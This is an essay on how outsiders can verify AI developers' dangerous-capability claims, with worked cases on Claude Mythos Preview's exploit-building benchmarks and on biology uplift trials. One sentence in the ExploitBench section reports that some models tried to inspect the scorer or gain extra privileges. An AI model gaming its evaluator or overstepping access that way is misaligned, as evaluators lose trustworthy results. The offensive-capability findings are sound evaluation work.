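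Even then, there are exceptions. Claveau also found that when independence is a matter of degree, more of it doesn't always bring stronger confirmation. Claveau and Grenier show that the thesis can fail whatever the probability that the sources are unreliable. Both earlier models assume that an unreliable instrument tells you nothing. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) questions this assumption and allows for instruments that are noisy or only partly biased. Most AI tests are probably of this kind. For example, a scorer that is too generous inflates every model's score, but stronger models may still score higher.

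The more common problem for an outsider is that two tests are less independent than they look. Irvine argues that conceptual replications in psychology rarely produce a result through very different causal processes, because researchers design them from much the same theory. Agreement between them is therefore unsurprising.

Suppose the outsider borrows the developer's rule for what counts as a takeover, so that any repeatable flaw in the original test has a 0.5 chance of also affecting the new one. If the claim is false, the chance of a success rises from 0.05 to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335. After a success, the probability that the claim is true is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.335) = 0.64. Despite the work of a conceptual replication, this is only slightly above the 0.61 from a direct replication, which reruns the developer's own test.

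### What to expect for each kind of claim

The table shows how these results apply to the five kinds of claim, assuming the outsider has access to the right model version and has run working controls.

| Claim | What a conceptual replication can confirm | What it can refute | What needs the original tooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence claim with a checkable output | That the model can do it. One valid success is enough. | Very little. Failures lower belief only as far as the harness was good. Checking the output itself can show that it is not real. | How often the developer's setup succeeded, and how much people helped |
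| Score on a private test suite | That the score is plausible, if older models link the two tests | The broader ability the score is supposed to show, if several strong tests fail. It can't refute the score itself. | The exact figure, and any counting error or repeatable flaw behind it |
| Comparison | A ranking or a rough trend, if the gaps are large and hold across several harnesses | A general ranking, if it reverses on several good harnesses. One success by another model refutes "only this model can do it". | The size of the gap on the developer's test, and whether its harness suited one model better |
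| Below-threshold claim | Nothing conclusively. Independent null results raise belief a little, and less if the teams share blind spots. | The whole claim, with one valid result above the threshold under the stated conditions | How hard the developer searched, and which harnesses it tried and left out |
| Uplift to people | That the model helps similar people with a similar task, if a new trial finds a clear effect | A claim of no uplift, if a new trial finds a clear effect. A null trial counts against a claim of uplift only if it was large enough and people used the model well. | The size of the effect in the original trial, which depends on its tasks, participants and scoring |

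## Worked case: Claude Mythos Preview and software vulnerabilities

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and decided against a general release, partly because the model was so good at attacking software. It gave access to selected companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own code first. Anthropic's researchers published their evidence the same day. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, make three claims, each of a different kind:

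1. The model finds flaws that nobody knew about, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. This is an existence claim.
2. The model builds working exploits, meaning attacks that use a flaw to achieve something, such as taking control of a machine. This is an existence claim too, but about a different ability.
3. The model is far ahead of its predecessors. This is a comparison.

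In the simulated-network case, the outsider could use the model but had none of the tooling. Anthropic described its harness for Claude Mythos Preview fairly well, but few outsiders could get access to the model.

### What Anthropic disclosed and withheld

Anthropic used a simple harness. It put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet access, and started Claude Code, its coding agent, with a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and either reported a flaw with a demonstration or reported none. Anthropic first had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain something interesting, then assigned each copy of the model a different file to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

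That is enough for someone with access to the model to build a similar harness. Carlini and colleagues also report how many runs some of their findings took, which model reports often omit. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

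They withheld the exact prompt, the run records and, above all, the software flaws. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing them would have helped attackers.

The amount of human help varied. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and that nobody intervened after the first request. For some of the browser exploits, staff worked with the model to make an attack more severe. An outsider who sees only the finished exploit can't tell how much people helped.

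The claim that Mythos Preview was far ahead rested on private scores. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many attempts this took, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The test target also imitated only part of Firefox and left out the sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attack.

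### Checking the flaws without the model

Outsiders can check a patched flaw without the model or the harness. For example, the FreeBSD flaw has a public identifier, CVE-2026-4747, and anyone with an unpatched version of the system can confirm that the flaw exists.

For unpatched flaws, Anthropic used *cryptographic commitments*. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Nobody can work backwards from it to the file or, in practice, make a second file with the same hash. Carlini and colleagues published the hashes of 15 documents, each describing or demonstrating a flaw, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Outsiders can then recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had that exact file in April.

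Until then a commitment proves very little, because the files could be empty, as Carlini and colleagues admit. Even an opened file shows only that Anthropic had the exploit, not that the model wrote it unaided.

Anthropic (2026) has since scaled up the method with a public dashboard. On 2 November, the dashboard listed 7,349 hashes and the counts below, which cover all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview.

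| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 629 patches are the best evidence here, because in each case the people responsible for the software changed their code. The 94.2% confirmation rate is weaker evidence because Anthropic engaged the firms, gave priority to the most serious findings, and counts a flaw as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. The rate also excludes the 3,225 of 5,087 reports that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without the firms' review.

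The dashboard also allows a check on the model's severity ratings. In April, outside experts had agreed exactly with the model's rating for 89% of 198 flaws, and from this Carlini and colleagues estimated that they had over a thousand other critical flaws. By November the firms had rated 1,868 findings and agreed exactly on 88%. But of the 302 findings Claude had rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%. The overall rate is high because most findings fall in the "high" category, where the firms and the model rarely disagree. A count of critical flaws based only on the model's ratings is therefore probably too high.

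Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. This weakens the commitments, because an outsider who wants to rely on a date needs a copy of the page saved at the time. But Anthropic marks withdrawn commitments and leaves them on the list, so it can't quietly drop the ones that turn out badly.

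### The UK government's test

The flaws show that the model can find vulnerabilities, but they show little about how it compares with other models. Outsiders had to run it on their own tasks to make that comparison.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so with its own tasks and harness. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

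Three out of ten matches the hypothetical developer's 30%, but with only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The three successes still prove that the model can succeed under the test's conditions, where the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but says it can't be sure whether the same holds for well-defended ones.

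### Two benchmarks for exploits

Taking over a network and building an exploit are different constructs. Two public benchmarks that appeared in May 2026 come closer to testing Anthropic's second claim. Both give the model a known flaw, so neither tests whether it can discover one.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Each model received a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and had 300 turns to get as far as it could. Software checked 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to *code execution*, which means running any program the attacker chooses. Every model used the same harness and had three attempts per flaw, with the browser's usual defences on.

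Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, and on 16 with a second version of the harness that sent reminders when a model stalled or ran short of turns. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the results, combines the two versions to get 21. No other model achieved code execution with either version, though GPT-5.5 did with OpenAI's own harness, Codex.

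Sources disagree on how many flaws GPT-5.5 exploited to get outside V8's sandbox. Lee and Brumley report one, while Cheng and colleagues and Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, report two, perhaps because the public scoreboard changed after the paper came out. Bugcrowd's announcement makes a larger error by crediting GPT-5.5 with getting past the sandbox on around half of the flaws. In the paper, GPT-5.5, with reminders or with Codex, gained some control *inside* the sandbox on about half of them.

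Lee and Brumley guarded against false successes. The scorer ran each submission several times with different memory layouts, and gave no credit to 429 submissions that relied on a fixed value. Some models' attempts to inspect the scorer or gain extra privileges also received no credit. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorized solutions, since write-ups of some flaws are public.

The models had the same turn limit, but their attempts did not cost the same. An average attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204, while one by GPT-5.5 cost $51 in the shared harness and $10 in Codex. The Decoder infers that OpenAI might close the gap by spending more. Lee and Brumley doubt it, because the weaker models' failures did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. That is a good reason to doubt that longer attempts would help, but it doesn't address whether more attempts would. For the price of one attempt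 by Mythos Preview, an attacker could make about twenty with GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Lee and Brumley didn't test what that would achieve.

The second benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is larger, with 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each model ran in its developer's recommended harness and had one two-hour attempt per flaw, with the usual defences off. To succeed, a model had to retrieve a secret that only a real break-in could reach. An AI judge then had to agree that the model had used the assigned flaw and not another.

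The table gives the main results from all three tests.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, full takeover of "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a newer version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 (Opus 4.6) |
| ExploitBench, shared harness without reminders | 18 of 41 | 0 | 0 (Opus 4.7) |
| ExploitGym, using the intended flaw | 157 of 898 | 120 | 15 (Opus 4.6) |
| ExploitGym, using any flaw | 226 of 898 | 210 | 36 (Opus 4.6) |
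| ExploitGym, successes that survived with defences on | 45 of 157 | 21 of 120 | 0 of 15 (Opus 4.6) |

Mythos Preview is far ahead of Opus 4.6 in every test that included both, which was Anthropic's original claim. Its lead over GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after the April announcement, depends on how success is counted. On ExploitGym, it leads by 37 tasks if the model must use the intended flaw, but by 16 if any break-in counts, and an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. Overall, though, the gap widened as conditions got harder. With defences switched back on, Mythos Preview kept more than twice as many of its successes as GPT-5.5 did, which fits the result on ExploitBench.

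The two models also solved different tasks, which a single ranking doesn't show. With one attempt at each task, Mythos Preview solved 56 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 that Mythos Preview did not.

### Who ran the model?

AISI ran Mythos Preview itself. On the two benchmarks, Anthropic did much of the work, and the accounts of how much don't fully match.

For ExploitBench, Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley for verification, which they completed. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied free use of its models but had no involvement in the measurements. These statements can hardly both be true as worded. Anthropic's account seems more likely, because the company has no obvious reason to overstate its own part. If that account is right, Anthropic controlled which version ran and which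 attempts it handed over. The Decoder reports that Lee, who has found more than 20 browser flaws, went through the Mythos transcripts one by one. That review is a serious check against false successes, but it can't reveal runs that Lee never received.

Other outsiders can't repeat Lee's check. Lee and Brumley published the benchmark's code and the transcripts for the public models, but not those for Mythos Preview.

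Both sides agree that Anthropic ran the ExploitGym trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but they disagree about the prompts. Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical for all models, while Wang and colleagues disclose that Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file. The file could account for part of Mythos Preview's 37-task lead over GPT-5.5, though it is hard to see how it could turn 15 successes into 157.

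The judging also differed. Two AI judges, one built on GPT-5.5 and one on Opus 4.6, assessed most models' successes, and people settled any disagreements. Anthropic's trials used only the Opus judge. In a check against human experts, that judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 break-ins that had used the wrong flaw. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have used the wrong flaw. That is too few to matter here, but readers can estimate this only because Wang and colleagues published the audit.

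Two of the benchmark's authors, Carlini and Nasr, work at Anthropic and also signed its April announcement. This overlap is less of a concern than it looks, because other authors work at OpenAI and Google, and the academic authors designed the test.

A third Anthropic benchmark tests models on stealing money from faulty smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency). Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model. Anthropic helped design the test, ran it, and compared only its own models on the 12 contracts, so the result adds little independent support. But Anthropic released the harness and data, so others can test different models.

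### Two versions with one name

Some of the early argument about whether Mythos Preview was exceptional came from confusing two versions of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that there was an early version and a much stronger one, which Project Glasswing's members received in April. Several published tests used the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, so people who called the two models equal were right about the version they had data for.

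AISI's results show the same thing. In its first test, Claude Mythos Preview took over the network "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, as GPT-5.5 later did. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. That difference alone is weak evidence that the newer version is better, since two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. The second network, "Cooling Tower", provides stronger evidence, because the first version never completed it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

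When AISI reported that first failure, it noted that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment that the network was designed to test. The result was therefore only weak evidence that Mythos Preview couldn't attack industrial systems, and it came from a version that Anthropic was about to replace.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead (1 to 5), though the intervals overlap. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement at building exploits.

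That conclusion looks right, but the index adds no independent confirmation because it includes runs already counted in the benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's networks and Anthropic's smart-contract test. If Cheng and colleagues' account is correct, Anthropic ran its own model on three of these four.

### Is it better at finding flaws?

The evidence for a lead in discovery is much weaker. Epoch AI found that 21 large organizations recorded 142% more high-severity and critical flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in free credits for using it. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for a search on that scale.

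The organizations' own reports are favourable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model on par with elite security researchers. But these organizations received free credits, and secrecy may have affected which results became public. Gizmodo describes early members of Project Glasswing as under heavy pressure to keep everything secret, a policy Anthropic later relaxed.

Mythos Preview's weakest result was on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

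The model found one unknown flaw in curl, so the result is consistent with the claim that it can find such flaws. The result is some evidence against a large lead, but it is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many flaws were left in curl. If there was only one, a perfect tool would have found no more. The maintainers could have settled this by planting a few subtle flaws in a copy of the code as a positive control and counting how many each tool found.

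The share of real findings, one in five, is also far below the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. Part of the difference is probably due to the code rather than the model, because the same rate of false alarms produces a much larger share of false reports when real flaws are rare.

Anthropic's private tests come closest to a like-for-like comparison. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview reached the two lowest levels 595 times, compared with about 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also reached the top level, full control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did. Its lead was therefore roughly twofold in finding crashes and far greater in exploiting them. This agrees with Epoch AI's reading of the public evidence, but outsiders can't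 rerun the tests.

### Other models on Anthropic's examples

Some sceptics instead tested other models on the flaws that Anthropic had published. Such a test bears only on whether Mythos Preview is special, because Mythos Preview still found the OpenBSD flaw even if a cheap model can find it too.

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports the best-known replication attempt. Fort, who founded AISLE, a company that finds and repairs software flaws with AI, argues that the system built around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in the answer, as does Anthropic.

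Fort cut the flawed function out of FreeBSD's code, told eight models that it handled data from the network, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including a small model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models explained it fully, another explained it partly, and a third called the code secure.

*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) overstates AISLE's result when it says AISLE was able to "replicate many of Anthropic's published anecdotes". Fort tested whether models could recognize a flaw in code already selected for them, which is a different ability from finding one in a whole operating system. Mythos Preview searched hundreds of files in FreeBSD without knowing whether there was anything to find. Fort's models received only the relevant function, and some prompts also hinted at the kind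 of error to look for.

The original test also lacked a negative control. A reader, Chase Brower, supplied one by giving a small model the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still called it vulnerable. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions:

| | Called vulnerable | Called safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed function | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Repaired function | 12 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

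A verdict of "vulnerable" is weak evidence of a real flaw here. The models gave it every time for flawed code and two-thirds of the time for repaired code, so by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 ÷ 0.67 = 1.5. If one function in a hundred has a flaw, the verdict raises the probability from 1% to about 1.5%. Anyone searching a large program this way would still have to check about two-thirds of its functions by hand.

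The factor of 1.5 is an average over six models whose results differed widely. Three models never recognized the repair. GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs, but it raised a false alarm on another of Fort's tests, so it is not a reliable detector. The factor may be too pessimistic for ordinary code, because the test used a repaired function, which still looks much like a flawed one.

Fort published the follow-up in the same article and acknowledges the limits of the work. The models had no tools and couldn't run code. Because they received the right function, their results are an upper bound on what they would achieve if they had to find it themselves. Fort doesn't dispute that Mythos Preview is very capable, and accepts that building exploits may depend more on having the best model.

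Fort replies to the objection about isolated functions by saying that a good harness would isolate them anyway. Anthropic's harness, for example, sent each copy of the model to one file. Fort also thinks the false alarms show why the surrounding system matters. This reply has some merit, but it assumes the point in dispute, because in Anthropic's harness Mythos Preview itself ranked the files, found the flaw within a file and weeded out the false reports. To show that a cheap model could take its place, AISLE would have to put one into such a harness, run it over all of FreeBSD, and count the real and false reports.

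AISLE's own record is stronger evidence for Fort's position. Since mid-2025, AISLE has used a range of models to find more than 180 flaws with public identifiers in over 30 projects, including all 12 in a single security release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Outsiders can check these flaws, just as they can check Anthropic's. They show that models other than Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws in heavily tested software. Anthropic never claimed otherwise, and Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

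AISLE's record can't show how much of the work the model did, because AISLE's harness is private too.

### A verdict on each claim

| Claim in April 2026 | Verdict | What still depends on Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| It finds unknown flaws | Confirmed. Patches and public identifiers are enough. | How often it succeeds, and whether people helped |
| It builds working exploits | Confirmed for known flaws, on two public benchmarks, and for the FreeBSD flaw. | The most impressive exploits, until Anthropic opens the commitments |
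| It is far ahead at building exploits | Confirmed against Opus 4.6. It also led GPT-5.5 overall, by a margin that varies with the test. | That Anthropic passed on all its benchmark runs, and what the extra instruction file contained |
| It is far ahead at finding flaws | Not established. Anthropic's private test suggests about a twofold lead over Opus 4.6. | Nearly all of the evidence |

Later models can't overturn the first two verdicts, which are about what Mythos Preview did in April, but they can make the comparisons out of date, because those describe a lead on a particular date. In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it described as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. Epoch AI reports that on a set of long attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. After two months, Mythos Preview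 was no longer Anthropic's best model, but it was still well ahead of the company's Opus line.

In July, Anthropic made a new existence claim for Mythos Preview that was much easier to check. The model had found better attacks on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES and on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and then a candidate for a US standard. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic released two technical papers and a working program that should break a smaller version of HAWK in under four hours on a 96-core server. Anyone with such a server can run the program without the model or the harness. No product used HAWK, so Anthropic had no unpatched systems to protect and could publish the attack at once.

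## Worked case: biological and chemical risk

A successful result in weapons biology never becomes safe to publish, unlike a software flaw, which is safe to discuss once someone has patched it. Publishing a hash of a file describing the result wouldn't help, because the developer could never release the file for outsiders to check against the hash. Outsiders therefore lack the kind of evidence that was most useful to them for Mythos Preview, an output that anyone can check.

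Developers also have good reason to keep their test questions private. The claim that matters is usually about how much the model helps people, for example that someone with a science degree could get further towards a known weapon with the model than without it. A model's own score is only indirect evidence for that.

### One virology test in two formats

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot problems in laboratory protocols. In its April 2025 model report for o3, OpenAI gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, the same score of 59%. When SecureBio tested both models in a different format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, as Reed and colleagues describe. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would reasonably have concluded that its models had stopped improving at this task.

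OpenAI used a single-answer format, in which the model picks one correct option and can sometimes find it by ruling out the others. In SecureBio's format, the model must identify every correct statement in a list and gets no credit for the question if it misjudges even one.

A simplified calculation shows why the second format separates models better. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly gets 0.85⁵ = 44% of questions fully right, while one that judges 81% correctly gets 0.81⁵ = 35%. A four-point difference in judging statements becomes a nine-point difference in the score. Guessing also helps less, because it would get about 20% of five-option questions right in the single-answer format but only 1 in 32, or 3%, in the second.

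OpenAI's report named the format, but SecureBio published its recommended format only later, so readers could not have known that a harder version would separate the two models. The report also gave no confidence intervals, which could have shown that the models might differ despite the tie. Format may not be the whole explanation, since OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions.

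The format also affects comparisons with people. Human experts averaged 22.1% in SecureBio's harder format, and o3 scored 44% in the same one, about twice as high. Its 59% came from the easier format, so comparing that score with the expert average makes o3's result look nearly three times as high.

Even with the format fixed, small gaps between models are unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives scores from before and after Anthropic updated its software for running the test. With the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%. With the new software, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%, which reverses their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and an outsider shouldn't treat a gap of three or four points on this test as a ranking.

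### Thirty-three questions that outsiders can't judge

Outsiders can argue about the Virology Capabilities Test because they know what kind of task it sets and SecureBio can run it on other models, but they can't do the same for the 33 private questions on weapons knowledge that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether these questions have precise or open-ended instructions, or whether a good answer is a general summary or a detailed technical one. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* calls Anthropic's threshold for this test "absurd", but nobody can judge whether it is without knowing what the questions require. For the same reason, an outsider who wrote new questions on the same subject and got a different score could not interpret the difference.

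Anthropic is right not to publish such questions, but it could ask a trusted outside group to sort them by type and publish the totals, for example 20 on recall and 13 on planning. Readers would then know much more about what the evaluation measures, without learning anything sensitive.

SecureBio already runs its private tests for developers without sharing the solutions and reports only overall scores, so developers can't train for particular tasks. It also holds back some tasks from everyone. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the held-back ones, it may have seen the shared tasks in training.

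### Developers' own trials

Uplift trials test the claim about people more directly. Anthropic ran a controlled trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and found notable uplift. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4 and released it with stricter safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues think such trials can be very informative, but less so if third parties can't examine the methods.

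Anthropic later tested whether people could write a virology laboratory protocol. *Section 2*, an online summary of the safety tests in the Mythos Preview model report, gives the results. No participant produced a complete protocol. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5.

People unexpectedly did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. Either Opus 4.6 really was worse at virology, or a difference of one error can come from who happened to take part, in which case some of Mythos Preview's lead could come from that too. These figures compare models with each other, so they don't show how much a model helps people beyond what they could do with only the internet.

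For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group ran a 16-hour exercise in which five teams planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. The two teams with relevant specialists scored slightly higher than the three without. But graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with Frontier Design Group that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

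No team in the exercise worked without a model, so it can't show how much of this was due to Mythos 5.1. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but that is only their opinion.

The exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November also relied on estimates. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, this estimate implies that the model made people about seven times as fast, which a control group could have tested.

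### A laboratory trial and a computer trial

The most informative independent result comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the assessors didn't know who had used a model.

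The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models may have helped with smaller steps. On a task that involved keeping cells alive, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without (p = 0.059). People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6.

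The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders about the design but gave them no authority over it, and registered the main outcome in advance, which limits how much a funder could have influenced the result.

Models helped novices much more in a trial of computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for some of them. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28%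 with them, and the higher score is above the experts' average.

This trial has weaker controls. Only ten people answered the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without models instead of being assigned at random. A few found some of the public questions online.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Model version | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, protocol trial | People assisted by a model | Write a virology protocol | Mythos Preview | People using Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5 | 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 and 5.6 |
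| Anthropic, crop exercise | Five teams, each with a biologist and a model expert | Plan a defence against a crop disease | Mythos 5.1 | Specialist and generalist teams, all with the model | Specialists slightly ahead |
| Anthropic, November exercise | 16 people in each of two scenarios | Develop a research plan in 16 hours | Mythos 5.2 | Graders' estimate of the time needed without it | 15 working days |
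| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Mid-2025 models from three developers | Internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Mostly mid-2025 models from the same developers | Internet only | Over 17% accuracy, against about 5% |

### Do the two trials conflict?

The studies by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation and compared them with the same alternative, so neither choice explains why their results differ so much. Chance is a possible explanation but an unlikely one. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had a 73% chance of detecting a threefold increase in the odds of success, and a better chance of detecting the roughly fourfold increase that Zhang and colleagues found on the computer.

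The better explanation is that the trials measured different abilities: answering questions about laboratory procedures and carrying them out. The study cited by CSIS, in which models helped non-experts write a feasible protocol, fits this explanation because writing a protocol, like answering questions, doesn't require laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap is so wide partly because experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. They also suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants may also not have used the models well, since 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work. Novices in the computer trial had a similar problem, since the models alone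 often scored higher than novices using them.

Measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group receives. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, every participant got the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. Participants scored 53% with models and 58% without. They think the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem, though missing instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less certain. Still, a developer and an outsider could test the same people on the same task and disagree about uplift because one of them gave the comparison group better materials.

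### What the laboratory result shows about newer models

The laboratory result is weak evidence even about the models that Hong and colleagues tested. They had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If a doubling and no effect seemed equally likely beforehand, the null result lowers the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 450 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from such a low base.

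The study by Hong and colleagues shows very little about newer models. GPT-5 became available to participants on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and the study tested no later models. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and people's skill in using them are all improving.

Repeating the trial with current models would take about 23,000 hours of participants' time, and the models would probably be out of date by publication, as the models tested in summer 2025 were when the results appeared in February 2026. A shorter trial could score only the intermediate steps, which show partial progress that the completion rate misses. It would support a narrower claim, but the results could come out while developers still offer the model.

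### How Anthropic reaches its threshold judgements

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI similarly placed its biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 above its "High" threshold and below "Critical".

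The CB-1 judgement is a precaution. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, so it assumes that its recent models do and applies the matching safeguards. An outside trial that found no uplift would not show that this decision was wrong.

The CB-2 judgement is a below-threshold claim, and most of the evidence for it is expert opinion. For Mythos 5.1, experts developed dangerous scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemists, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. Because there were only three chemists and they disagreed so much, a different panel could easily have given different ratings.

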